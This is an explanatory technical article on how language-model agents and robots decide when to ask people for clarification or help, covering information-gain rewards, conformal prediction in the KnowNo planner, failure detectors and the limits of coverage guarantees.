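The formula contains no actions or losses, so it can favour useless questions. Suppose a robot is putting away leftovers and thinks the person is equally likely to eat them for lunch or dinner. The leftovers belong in the fridge either way, so asking "lunch or dinner?" would gain one bit of information but have no value. If the robot is 90% sure which bowl to microwave and the person is truthful, asking which bowl would gain only 0.47 bits but be worth 10. An agent that ranks questions by information gain would ask about the meal first, even if microwaving the wrong bowl lost 10,000.

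Information gain has an advantage over a value-of-information rule that looks only one question ahead. In the example of the two housemates, each answer gives the agent one bit of information about what they chose, even though neither answer has value without the other. An agent that keeps asking while it can gain a bit would ask both questions and bring the right bowls. Information gain is therefore useful when most of what the agent could learn matters to its task, as in a guessing game where all wrong guesses are equally bad.

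### Training agents to ask informative questions

Researchers have used information gain to train language models to ask better questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a small model, a clarifier, to agents that handle simulated retail and airline requests. After the agent uses a software tool, the clarifier can ask the user a question or stay silent. Calculating expected information gain over every possible goal would take too long, so the training reward uses the true goal, which the researchers know:

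reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

The researchers divide both terms by the length of the goal's text and score silence as zero. They also had to make the simulated user less forthcoming, because revealing the goal in reply to a vague question would have rewarded vague questions.

Averaged over five agents, task success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one, which asked 1.2 questions per task and added 0.3 steps in total. With one of those agents, an untrained clarifier of the same size asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered success. When the researchers raised the trained clarifier's question limit, success rose up to an intermediate limit, then levelled off or fell. The gains are small in absolute terms. On the 115 retail tasks, the average improvement of 1.4 percentage points amounts to fewer than two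 extra successes per agent. The airline improvement was larger, at 5.4 points, but covered only 50 tasks.

This reward avoids part of the leftovers problem, because a fact that neither appears in the goal nor helps predict it should earn little or nothing. However, every word of the goal counts equally, so a detail with serious consequences earns no more than a trivial one that is equally hard to predict. The reward also includes no penalty for asking, so any question that makes the goal even slightly more likely scores higher than not asking.

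*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) separates the choice of question from the decision to ask. Its method, CIGAsk, rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct final answer. It also adds 0.3 when the agent asks about a query labelled ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 when the agent fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about one labelled clear. Answering a clear query directly adds nothing.

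The researchers tested the method on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. The full version asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous queries and 26.0% of the clear ones. Without the bonus, those figures fell to 17.1% and 3.6%. Without the information-gain reward, the agent still asked about 76.3% of the ambiguous queries, but its final answers after asking were less accurate. In this experiment, the information-gain reward mainly improved the questions, and the agent learned from the labels when to ask. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly six in ten of the full version's requests for help would be about clear queries. All the results come from single training runs with a cooperative simulated user.

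CIGAsk measures information gain with a frozen copy of the model. When the researchers used the model being trained instead, it asked about only 23.3% of the ambiguous queries, and its overall accuracy score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. Deng and colleagues let the model being trained score its own questions, so their results might improve with a frozen copy, though the tasks are different. Li and colleagues describe InfoPO, another 2026 method, which rewards a question by how much the reply changes what the agent is likely to do. The leftovers question would get no reward, because the food goes in the fridge either way.

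The bonus in CIGAsk implies a threshold for asking. If a is the probability that a query is ambiguous, asking earns an average bonus of 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a) and answering directly earns −0.3a, so asking earns more when a is above one third. Making the bonus larger or smaller would not move this threshold, because the 0.3 cancels out. The other rewards can change the agent's behaviour, but the bonus's threshold stays at one third whether a wrong answer would be a minor nuisance or a serious financial error.

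## How do robot planners use conformal prediction to decide when to ask?

CIGAsk builds a threshold into a model through training. Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book, finds a threshold after training, without changing the model. Ren and colleagues believe they were the first to use it for robots that plan in language. Their method, KnowNo, works with any language model whose answer probabilities are available, and it needs a few hundred labelled examples.

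### From an instruction to a prediction set

KnowNo first prompts a language model with a description of the scene, the person's instruction and a few sample lists of options from other scenes. The model replies with four possible next steps. The sample lists steer it towards steps that differ in meaning. Without them, it might offer both "put the sponge in the top drawer" and "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it", and divide its probability between two descriptions of the same action.

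KnowNo then adds "an option not listed here", shuffles the five options and labels them A to E. It prompts the model again for the letter of the correct option and uses each letter's probability as that option's score.

In Ren and colleagues' bowl example, putting the plastic bowl in the microwave scores 0.44 and putting the metal one there scores 0.41. Putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin scores 0.08, and putting the metal one in the landfill bin scores 0.03. The cutoff is 0.21, so the first two options stay in the prediction set and the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?"

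The robot acts alone only if exactly one option passes the cutoff and enters the set. If several pass, the person chooses among them, and if none passes, the robot asks for help. Whether the robot asks therefore usually depends on whether the second-best option passes. With a cutoff of 0.21, a robot that assigns a confidence of 0.75 to one bowl and 0.25 to the other would ask. A robot that assigns 0.6 to one option and 0.1 to each of the other four would act, although it is less confident in its top option.

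### How past cases set the cutoff

To find the cutoff, the designer collects scenarios like those the robot will meet, runs both prompts on each and marks the right option. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could gather these scenarios in someone's home, with the person telling it what they meant. For their experiments, they drew 400 scenarios at random from templates. Labelling took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several.

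Researchers call these cases the calibration set, but the procedure does not make the model's scores calibrated in the sense used so far. Options with a score of 0.44 may still be right far more or less often than 44% of the time.

Each calibration case gets a nonconformity score, κ, which is high when the model gave the right option a low score:

κ_i = 1 − (the model's score for the right option in case i)

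The designer sorts the N values of κ from smallest to largest and picks one of them, q̂, according to the error level ε:

k = ⌈(N + 1) × (1 − ε)⌉

q̂ = the k-th smallest of κ_1, …, κ_N

The brackets mean "round up". For a new instruction, the prediction set holds every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose a designer has 19 calibration cases and tolerates misses in 10% of tasks. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest values of κ are 0.74, 0.80 and 0.93, the 18th smallest is 0.80, and the robot keeps options that score at least 0.20. This cutoff would have kept the right option in 18 of the 19 calibration cases and dropped it in the other, where it scored only 0.07.

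A designer who tolerates only a 5% error rate has to use the 19th value, 0.93, so the cutoff falls to 0.07. The set for the bowl instruction then grows to three options, because putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin scores 0.08. Below 5%, the formula requires a 20th value, which does not exist, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases.

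### Why the right option is usually in the set

The argument for this procedure depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. If the 19 calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable and we rank all 20 by κ, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest.

The new case's right option drops out of the set only when its κ is larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19. In that situation at least 18 cases rank below it, so it must be 19th or 20th out of 20. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%, if there are no ties. The formula uses N + 1 instead of N because the new case has to be part of the ranking. In general:

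P(the right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

This probability is called the coverage. The ranking explains why the guarantee holds even for a poorly calibrated model. GPT-3.5's preference for options D and E, for example, distorts the calibration cases and the new case alike, and the cutoff adjusts to it. But a poor model often assigns low scores to right options, which lowers the cutoff, lengthens the sets and makes the robot ask more often. The guarantee also requires the new case to resemble the calibration cases, which it may not if the robot moves from a tidy kitchen to a cluttered one.

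### How coverage becomes a success rate

Even when the set contains the right option, the robot may need a person to choose it. Ren and colleagues assume that when the robot asks, the person picks the right option if it is in the set. If the right choice is "an option not listed here", the person says what to do instead. If the set doesn't contain the right option, the person stops the robot.

With that kind of help, the robot can fail only when the set leaves out the right option. If the right option is the only one in the set, the robot takes it without asking, and if the set also contains others, the person helps the robot choose the right one. Coverage of at least 85% therefore guarantees that at least 85% of tasks succeed, assuming the robot can carry out the steps it chooses.

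The remaining 15% of tasks can fail in two ways. If the set contains only the metal bowl, the robot puts it in the microwave. If the set contains several wrong options, the person stops the robot and the food stays cold. Both count as misses, so ε limits the share of tasks that fail, and the share that end in a harmful action may be much smaller.

Ren and colleagues also want the robot to ask as little as possible. They cite a theorem that no other method with the same coverage produces smaller sets on average than KnowNo, provided that the model's scores match the true probabilities. But smaller sets don't always mean fewer questions. If two instructions have sets of one and three options, the average is two and the robot asks once. If both have sets of two options, the average is still two, but the robot asks twice. Ren and colleagues leave minimising the number of questions to future work.

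### One calibration set for many tasks

The 10% error level in the small example is an average over calibration sets as well as new tasks. A designer will normally calibrate once and use the same cutoff for months, so an unlucky calibration set can keep the error rate above 10% for that whole time. With 19 cases and an error level of 10%, about 8% of possible calibration sets leave the robot with a true coverage below 80%, and about 1% leave it below 70%.

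Ren and colleagues therefore use a stronger guarantee, which Vovk proved in 2012, for the particular calibration set that the designer happens to have. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of that set:

coverage ≥ Beta⁻¹(δ; N + 1 − v, v), where v = ⌊(N + 1) × ε̂⌋

Here ε̂ is the error level the designer enters in the cutoff formula, and the lower brackets mean "round down". A random number from a Beta distribution with those two parameters falls below the right side with probability δ. The designer lowers ε̂ until the right side reaches the coverage they want.

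With KnowNo's 400 cases and δ of 0.01, the formula gives an ε̂ of about 0.11 instead of 0.15 for a target of 85%, so the designer takes the 357th smallest κ instead of the 341st. This lowers the cutoff, so the robot asks somewhat more often, but the designer can be 99% sure that their calibration set gives the coverage they asked for.

### Plans with several steps

Sorting three foods onto two plates takes three decisions. If each decision had a 15% chance of a miss, as many as 45% of tasks could have at least one. The ranking argument also fails within a task, because what the robot sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first.

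KnowNo deals with both problems by treating a whole task as one case. A sequence's score is the lowest score the right option receives at any step. For example, if the right options in one calibration task score 0.70, 0.35 and 0.90, the sequence scores 0.35 and its κ is 0.65. The designer applies the same formula to these sequence scores to get a cutoff.

A robot can apply the cutoff to each step as it arrives, without scoring steps it hasn't seen yet. This works because a sequence's score is the lowest of its step scores, which is above the cutoff exactly when all of them are. The sets the robot builds this way contain the whole right sequence just as often as if it had seen every step in advance.

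The guarantee holds even though the calibration sequences follow only right actions and a real robot may take wrong ones. As long as every set so far has contained the right option, the robot has taken the right action at every step, alone or with help. Once a set leaves out the right option, the task already counts as a failure under the guarantee, so later mistakes don't change the result. Longer tasks call for more help because a sequence with more steps has more chances to include a low score, which lowers the cutoff.

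Some instructions have several acceptable answers. If a person asks for a soda and would be happy with a Coke or a Sprite, KnowNo calibrates on whichever of the two the model scores higher. The guarantee then covers only that drink, so the prediction set need not include both, and the robot can bring the Coke without asking.

### What happened in the 2023 experiments

Ren and colleagues ran most of their tests with PaLM 2, a Google language model released in 2023. In the first tests, a simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague in one of three ways. Some used an unusual word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. Some gave an unclear number, such as "a few blocks". Others didn't specify a direction, saying only "next to the green bowl" when the person preferred a particular side.

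The most informative comparison was with Simple Set, which uses the same scores. It adds options from the highest score down until their total reaches 1 − ε, which would give the right coverage if the model were well calibrated. With a target of 85% and 200 trials per method for each kind of vagueness, KnowNo's success rates were closest to the target overall. When Ren and colleagues varied the target, KnowNo matched Simple Set's success rate with less help, up to 24% less on the vaguest instructions. Prompting the model to write out the prediction set itself did worst, with 35% success when directions were missing.

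At the 85% target, KnowNo asked about 18% of the instructions with unusual words, 69% of those with missing directions and 79% of those with unclear numbers. When the researchers scored each option by the probability of its whole sentence instead of a single letter, the robot asked about every instruction with an unclear number.

Two experiments used real robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. The target was 75%, and each method had 50 trials. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away objects, with a target of 85%. To make the comparison fair, Ren and colleagues gave Simple Set a looser error level, so that its planning success in simulation matched KnowNo's.

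| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, all trials |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0 |

Help made a large difference in both settings. KnowNo and Simple Set differed by only one completed sorting task out of 50, so the main result is that KnowNo needed less help. With so few trials, chance alone could easily move the 76% figure by six points, so its closeness to the 75% target is partly luck. To reach 76%, the robot asked the person for help in 92% of sorting trials, although the designers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose.

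In the kitchen experiments, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time, above the target, but it completed 76% of tasks because only about 86% of its movements worked. Ren and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any step it chooses, which they name as a main limitation.

They also tested the kitchen planner with two other models, without running the robot. GPT-3.5 had the same 87% planning success but asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%. A version of PaLM 2 trained to follow instructions averaged 1.86 options per set instead of 2.22, but it still asked 67% of the time because it had mostly shortened sets of three or four options, and the planner still asks when a set has two.

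In one published example, a robot skipped a question that a person would expect it to ask. It was told to put the soda in the drawer, and the kitchen had two drawers. The prediction set contained only the top one, because the model favoured top drawers. The person did mean the top drawer, so the case counted as a success. If the person had meant the other drawer, the robot would have put the soda in the wrong place without asking, and the case would have counted as one of the misses that the method tolerates.

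All these models date from 2023 or earlier, several generations ago. A current model would probably give right options higher scores and need less help, so these help rates are a poor guide to how often robots would need help today. The ranking argument applies equally to newer models.

### Shorter sets and missing skills

Researchers have since extended KnowNo to plans with sub-goals, teams of robots and planners that consult a knowledge base. Others have tried to reduce the number of questions by fine-tuning the model. Ren and colleagues had earlier tried to fine-tune GPT-3 on their scenarios, but it overfitted even with thousands of examples. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a planner to produce smaller prediction sets when conformal prediction is applied afterwards. It reports smaller sets and lower help rates than the methods it was compared with.

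Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address the case where a robot has the right plan but cannot carry it out. Their system takes several proposals from a control policy, a trained model that proposes movements directly. A learned simulator predicts where each proposal would lead, and a Gemini model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence. A vision-language model then scores these descriptions, along with a "none of the above" option, against the instruction.

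A conformal cutoff selects a set of options based on their scores, and the robot's next step depends on what the set contains. If the set holds one movement, the robot performs it. If it holds several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and demonstrate, and later learns from the correction. Distinguishing the two kinds of request is useful because a spoken answer takes the person a few seconds, while a demonstration takes much more effort. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement on ambiguous tasks over earlier systems of this type that do not calibrate the scores.

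Their calibration also differs from KnowNo's in ambiguous cases. Suppose a designer marks both drawers as acceptable for the soda, and the model gives 0.7 to the top one and 0.1 to the other. KnowNo would use the 0.7, because it needs only one acceptable option in the set, while Yuan and colleagues would use the 0.1. Enough cases like this lower the cutoff until both drawers stay in the set and the robot asks which one the person means. The lower cutoff also applies to clear instructions, where it can cause needless questions.

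### Detecting failure during a movement

Vision-language-action models produce long strings of tokens that encode movements, rather than a short list of options. An error may build up slowly as the gripper drifts off course. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) asked whether the uncertainty in those tokens could show when the robot needs help.

The researchers fine-tuned the model π0-FAST to control an arm in a toy kitchen and recorded 160 attempts at four tasks, such as lifting a carrot or putting corn in a pot. An annotator marked each step at which the robot's movement did not advance the task. For each token, the researchers calculated the entropy, the negative log-probability and two other measures of uncertainty. A small transformer with about 300,000 parameters took the full sequence of these values from a step as input and predicted whether the robot needed help.

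The comparison method reduced each step to one number, its entropy, and raised an alarm when that number crossed a conformal threshold. The researchers set the threshold to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. They then repeated the test on 469 attempts with new positions and unfamiliar objects, where the conformal guarantee no longer applies. The table's last column gives the F1 score, which combines the previous two columns and is high only when both are high.

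| Test conditions | Detector | Alarms that were justified | Needed help that it caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | Transformer | 80% | 78% | 0.78 |
| Same as in training | Conformal threshold | 32% | 82% | 0.45 |
| New positions and objects | Transformer | 73% | 43% | 0.53 |
| New positions and objects | Conformal threshold | 45% | 75% | 0.56 |

Under familiar conditions, the transformer was far more useful than the conformal threshold. The threshold missed 18% of the steps that needed help, which was within its guaranteed limit, but two thirds of its alarms were false. A person working with that robot would probably start ignoring them. Under new conditions, the transformer lost its advantage because it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. Karli and colleagues conclude that how uncertainty changes over time predicts trouble better than a single score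 per step, and the first half of the table supports this.

The experiment provides less evidence about conformal prediction itself, because the two detectors differ in the information they use as well as in how they set a threshold. A designer could limit missed help by applying a conformal threshold to the transformer's output, perhaps with fewer false alarms, but the study did not include that combination. The annotator's labels also mark clumsy movements, which are a different problem from an unclear instruction, since a robot given an unclear instruction can reach smoothly for the wrong bowl.

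*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned score with a statistical guarantee. The robot looks up demonstrations of similar tasks before it moves, but it can still move wrongly after finding good ones. A small added network predicts how far the robot's next movement is from what an expert would do. If the prediction is above a threshold, an expert supplies the movement. The researchers also trained this network on misleading demonstrations so that it would learn to recognise when a demonstration had misled the robot.

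Instead of ranking past scores, Liu and colleagues test each candidate threshold on complete tasks. The robot attempts all N calibration tasks with that threshold, and they count the failures, F. They then calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly ε:

p = P(B ≤ F), where B follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability ε

With K candidate thresholds and a total error probability δ, a threshold passes if p is at most δ/K. Among the thresholds that pass, the robot uses the one that led to the fewest requests for help. For example, with 100 tasks, ten candidates, a tolerated failure rate of 20% and a δ of 0.1, a threshold passes only if the robot fails at most 10 tasks. Without that margin, one of the ten thresholds could look good by chance.

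This method counts every kind of failure, including dropped objects, which KnowNo's guarantee leaves out. It also takes far more work, since the robot has to repeat the tasks for every candidate. The example above needs 1,000 attempts, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a real arm. Liu and colleagues tested the method on three robot models and four sets of simulated tasks. Average success rose by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of robot without the option to ask, partly because an expert did the hard parts. The robots met the chosen target in most settings.

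In all these systems, the threshold applies to the robot's own uncertainty, which may not match what the person beside it considers a good reason to interrupt. *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human Robot Alignment*, a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, compared the two and found that they only partly agree. Its author recommends calibrating a robot's requests to people's preferences about when it should ask.

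## What does the coverage guarantee promise, and what does it leave out?

At an error level of 15%, KnowNo's prediction sets contain the right option on at least 85% of tasks. This figure, which statisticians call marginal coverage, is an average over all the tasks a robot might meet. Coverage can be much lower on one kind of task if it is higher on the others.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Those ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if such patients are rare. For a robot, the problem is most serious when the errors fall on dangerous tasks, which could happen if a tenth of its tasks are dangerous and the model's scores are worse on those.

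| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Coverage | Misses per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| Dangerous | 10% | 40% | 6 |
| All | 100% | 85% | 15 |

The robot meets its 85% target but misses on most of the dangerous tasks. If every miss led to a wrong action, and a wrong action lost 5 on a harmless task and 100 on a dangerous one, the expected total loss over 100 tasks would be 645. If the same 15 misses were spread evenly over all tasks, it would be about 218.

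In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found this pattern in photographs of seven skin conditions. Average coverage was close to the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, a common condition, and below it for melanoma and the other five. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

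### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

A designer might prefer 85% coverage for each instruction in each scene, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Vovk proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that, without assumptions about the distribution, a method can guarantee this only with sets so large that they are nearly useless.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, a robot sees a scene that matches no calibration case exactly, and its method would leave the metal bowl out of the set for more than 15% of possible calibration samples. The second world is the same except that people always mean the metal bowl in this scene and in scenes almost identical to it. If those scenes are rare enough, calibration samples from the two worlds will almost always look the same. The method will therefore leave out the metal bowl about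 as often in the second world, where it is always the right option, so coverage for that scene will be below 85%.

A method that guarantees 85% coverage in every possible world must therefore include the metal bowl at least 85% of the time. The same argument applies to every other option, so with five options the average set would contain at least 4.25 of them, and the robot would ask about nearly everything.

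The result does not apply to inputs that recur exactly, because a designer could calibrate on the repeats. Written instructions can recur, but a full description of a cluttered kitchen rarely will. A designer can also assume that similar scenes have similar probabilities, which gives approximate conditional coverage with enough data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes many recent attempts to guarantee more than marginal coverage.

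Barber and colleagues examined the weaker goal of 85% coverage on every group that makes up at least a tenth of all tasks, whatever defines the group. A designer can achieve this by setting the overall error level to 1.5%, because even if all the misses fell in a single tenth of the tasks, the error rate there would be only 15%. But such a low error level makes the prediction sets much larger, and they proved that no method can do much better when predicting numerical outcomes.

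### Coverage by group

The requirement becomes manageable when the designer names a few groups in advance. Vovk's method calculates a separate cutoff for each group from that group's calibration cases. The ranking argument then works within each group, so a robot can have at least 85% coverage on harmless tasks and dangerous tasks separately. The designer can also choose a stricter error level for the dangerous group.

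Groups can depend on the options as well as on the instruction. For example, options that put metal in a microwave could have their own cutoff. The set would then contain such an option with the chosen probability when it is the right one.

The disadvantage is that each group needs enough calibration cases. If a designer draws 400 cases at random and a tenth are dangerous, the dangerous group has only 40. At an error level of 15%, the true coverage typically lands within about 2 percentage points of its average with 400 cases, and within about 5 points with 40. To be 99% sure of 85% coverage from 40 cases, the designer would need a cutoff low enough to keep the right option in all 40.

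Deliberately collecting dangerous cases solves much of this problem, because they only have to be a fair sample of dangerous cases. At the speeds Ren and colleagues reported, labelling the 99 cases needed for a 1% error level would take 22 minutes for single-step tasks and an hour for longer ones. Finding or staging the scenes would take additional time.

The effort of collecting calibration data grows quickly with the number of groups. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that fair coverage in medicine could require separate calibration data for every combination of disease and patient attribute, which would be difficult to collect for rare diseases. They also ask whether a designer with that much labelled data should use it to improve the classifier instead.

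### The error rate when the robot acts alone

A robot with 85% coverage can be right less than 85% of the time when it acts without asking, because the guarantee averages over all tasks, including those where it asks for help. Suppose that in 100 tasks the robot asks in 60 and acts alone in 40. If all 15 misses are among those 40, its unaided error rate is 15/40, or 37.5%.

Every wrong unaided action is also a miss, so such actions can make up at most a share ε of all tasks. If s is the share of tasks in which the robot acts alone, then:

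unaided error rate = P(wrong and acts alone) / s ≤ ε / s

Applied to the help rates in KnowNo's experiments, where the target was 85%, this bound gives the following limits.

| Experiment | Help rate | Highest unaided error rate the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual words | 18% | 18% |
| Kitchen robot | 67% | 45% |
| Missing directions | 69% | 48% |
| Unclear numbers | 79% | 71% |

The guarantee is therefore weakest for unaided actions when the robot asks most often. The actual error rates were probably well below these limits, because a robot usually acts alone when its model is most confident. Mehrtens and colleagues found that sets with one option had higher coverage than the average set in their skin data, but they attribute this to the classifier's scores and show that conformal prediction does not ensure it. With two possible answers, a method could achieve 90% coverage by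 returning both in 90% of cases and only the wrong one in the other 10%.

Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, explain why misses tend to gather in short sets: a set that contains every option cannot miss. With only two options, this leads to an exact formula, which Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove after finding incorrect versions in earlier papers. A set with both options is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so the remaining misses must be singletons:

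unaided error rate = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of singletons

If 3% of sets are empty and 40% are singletons, an error level ε of 15% gives an unaided error rate of (15 − 3) / 40, or 30%. This formula assumes that misses occur at exactly the rate ε. A designer can estimate the result without knowing the right answers, by counting empty sets and singletons over many new cases. With more than two options, sets of two or three can also miss, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

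The gap can be large in real data. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) describes an earlier analysis of drug candidates with an error level of 1%. Among the candidates whose prediction set contained only "active", more than 30% were inactive. By the bound above, this can happen only if at most about one in thirty candidates gets such a set.

### Guarantees for unaided actions

A designer can use the bound to choose the error level. If a robot acts alone on 40% of tasks, an error level of 0.15 × 0.4, or 6%, limits its unaided error rate to 15%. But lowering the error level makes the sets longer, so the robot acts alone less often and the level must be lowered again. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, proposed what they believe are the first procedures that control the miss rate among short or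 otherwise informative sets. One of them, InfoSP, resolves the circularity for a batch of cases by choosing the cases and the error level together.

Solomon and colleagues consider this approach too cautious when few cases qualify. They work out which sets an analyst should use if the true probabilities were known, then adjust the rule with calibration data so that the guarantee holds for a finite sample. For a robot that can act only on singletons, and that values every right unaided action equally, their rule says to act when:

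p ≥ μ × (1 − λ) / (1 + μ)

Here λ is the target for the unaided error rate, and μ is a multiplier that the designer adjusts to meet the target. The rule is a confidence threshold, of the same kind that Franc and Prusa derived for classifiers that may reject a case. Solomon and colleagues also give a version for cases that arrive one at a time, as a robot's instructions do.

Jin and Ren recalibrate for the cases already selected. For a robot, this means finding calibration cases that would also have led it to act alone, and calculating a new cutoff from their scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the same basic idea. The new cutoff may add a second option to some sets, and the robot would then ask for help. The guarantee covers all the cases the robot would originally have handled alone, including those it now asks about. Among the sets that still have one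 option, the miss rate can again be higher than ε.

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification instead of prediction sets when the aim is accurate unaided decisions. The designer uses labelled cases to find a confidence threshold above which a given accuracy is guaranteed. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compared the two approaches on requests to voice assistants. Conformal sets with a 10% error level had 90.4% coverage and contained an average of 1.67 possible intentions. The selective method gave a single answer to 94.0% of requests. Its wrong answers were guaranteed to be at most 6.3% of all requests, or about 6.7% of those it answered.

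A guarantee about answered cases requires enough answered cases in the calibration data. Mehrtens and colleagues tried the selective method on images of possible tumours and could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proposes a lighter calibration method for language models' answers, but its theory describes what happens as the sample grows. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) keeps prediction sets and adds a separate threshold for accepting a case.

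Ren and colleagues suggested a different improvement, producing more singletons so that the robot asks less. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for classifiers and often cuts the share of sets with more than one label by about 20%, while only slightly increasing average set size. If the robot that asks in 60 of 100 tasks asked in 48 instead, the bound on its unaided error rate would fall from 37.5% to 29%. Its actual error rate could still rise, because it would also act alone on 12 tasks that were previously too uncertain.

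### When new tasks differ from the calibration tasks

All these guarantees require new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks. Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated a tumour detector on images from three clinics, and coverage fell below the target on images from two others. It also fell when they kept the same clinics and changed the proportion of images that showed a tumour. In robotics, Karli and colleagues set a conformal threshold to limit missed requests for help to 20%, but the rate exceeded that limit when the positions and objects were new.

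A change in the mix of tasks is easy to overlook, because each task can look familiar. Suppose the robot with 90% coverage on harmless tasks and 40% on dangerous ones moves to a workshop where 30% of tasks are dangerous. Its average coverage falls from 85% to 75%, although its coverage on each kind of task is unchanged. Separate cutoffs that give both groups the same coverage would prevent this, because the average would no longer depend on how common each group is.

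The most direct repair is to recalibrate. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage with 1,000 images from the new clinics. If the designer knows how the mix has changed, reweighting the old cases can also work. Hullman and colleagues describe online methods as well, which keep adjusting the threshold during use. In a simple version, the robot updates its working error level after each task t:

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + γ × (ε − miss_t)

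Here miss_t is 1 if the set left out the right option and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target miss rate of 15% and γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.85 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.15. These changes cancel out when 15% of tasks end in a miss. If the kitchen changes and misses become more common, the working level falls and the robot asks for help more often.

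This method depends on feedback that a home robot may not get. When the robot asks, the person's reply shows whether the right option was in the set, but when it acts alone, it learns of a mistake only if someone points it out. If it counts silence as success, its working level will drift upwards and it will ask less often. The method also controls only a long-run average, so misses on dangerous tasks can still be offset by success on easy ones.

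A robot's own behaviour may change the tasks it receives. The blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* reports the computer scientist Ben Recht's objection that people often want uncertainty estimates for decisions that will change the distribution. Someone who notices that the robot always asks about bowls may start naming the bowl, or may stop naming it because the robot will ask anyway. KnowNo's calibration on whole sequences accounts for the effect of the robot's actions within a task, but not for this gradual change between tasks.

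### When the person gives a wrong answer

KnowNo's success rate also depends on the person choosing the right option whenever the set contains it. If people answer a share w of questions wrongly and the robot asks one question in a share A of tasks, then:

share of failed tasks ≤ ε + A × w

With an error level of 15% and a help rate of 60%, up to 18% of tasks could fail if 5% of the answers the robot receives are wrong. Wrong answers can add more failures in tasks with several steps, because the robot may ask more than once. In the food-sorting experiment it asked at 58% of steps, or about 1.7 times in a three-step task, so the same 5% rate of wrong answers could add nearly 9 percentage points to the failure rate.

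Lowering the error level can compensate, but it also makes the robot ask more often, and each extra question can get a wrong answer. If an error level of 11% raised the help rate to 80%, the bound would return to 15%. A robot that asked about everything would still fail on 5% of tasks.

Another human error makes failures worse without changing the success rate. KnowNo assumes that the person stops the robot when the set contains only wrong options, but a hurried person might pick the closest option instead. The task fails either way, but the robot takes a wrong action instead of stopping.

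Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) addresses human error for classifiers that refer cases to experts. It combines a separate conformal cutoff for each class with the cost of an expert's review and the expert's error rate to derive break-even points for referring a case. This is the closest existing fix, though it concerns expert review rather than robots and requires the designer to state costs, which KnowNo does not. The paper also cites experiments by Straitouri and colleagues in which showing experts a conformal set improved the accuracy of the human and the model together. A short list may therefore reduce the human errors that the guarantee doesn't cover.

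### Missing options and failed movements

The right option also has to be available. "An option not listed here" covers steps that the language model failed to propose, provided such failures are about as common in the calibration cases as in real use. It helps less when the robot's description of the scene is wrong. If the camera system misses the plastic bowl, the model may treat the instruction as clear and choose the metal bowl with high confidence. Ren and colleagues list this as a main limitation and hope to include perception errors in the calibration. The ranking argument would still apply, since it works for scores from any source. The designer would have to calibrate on the camera system's actual descriptions, including its mistakes, and label each case by the real scene.

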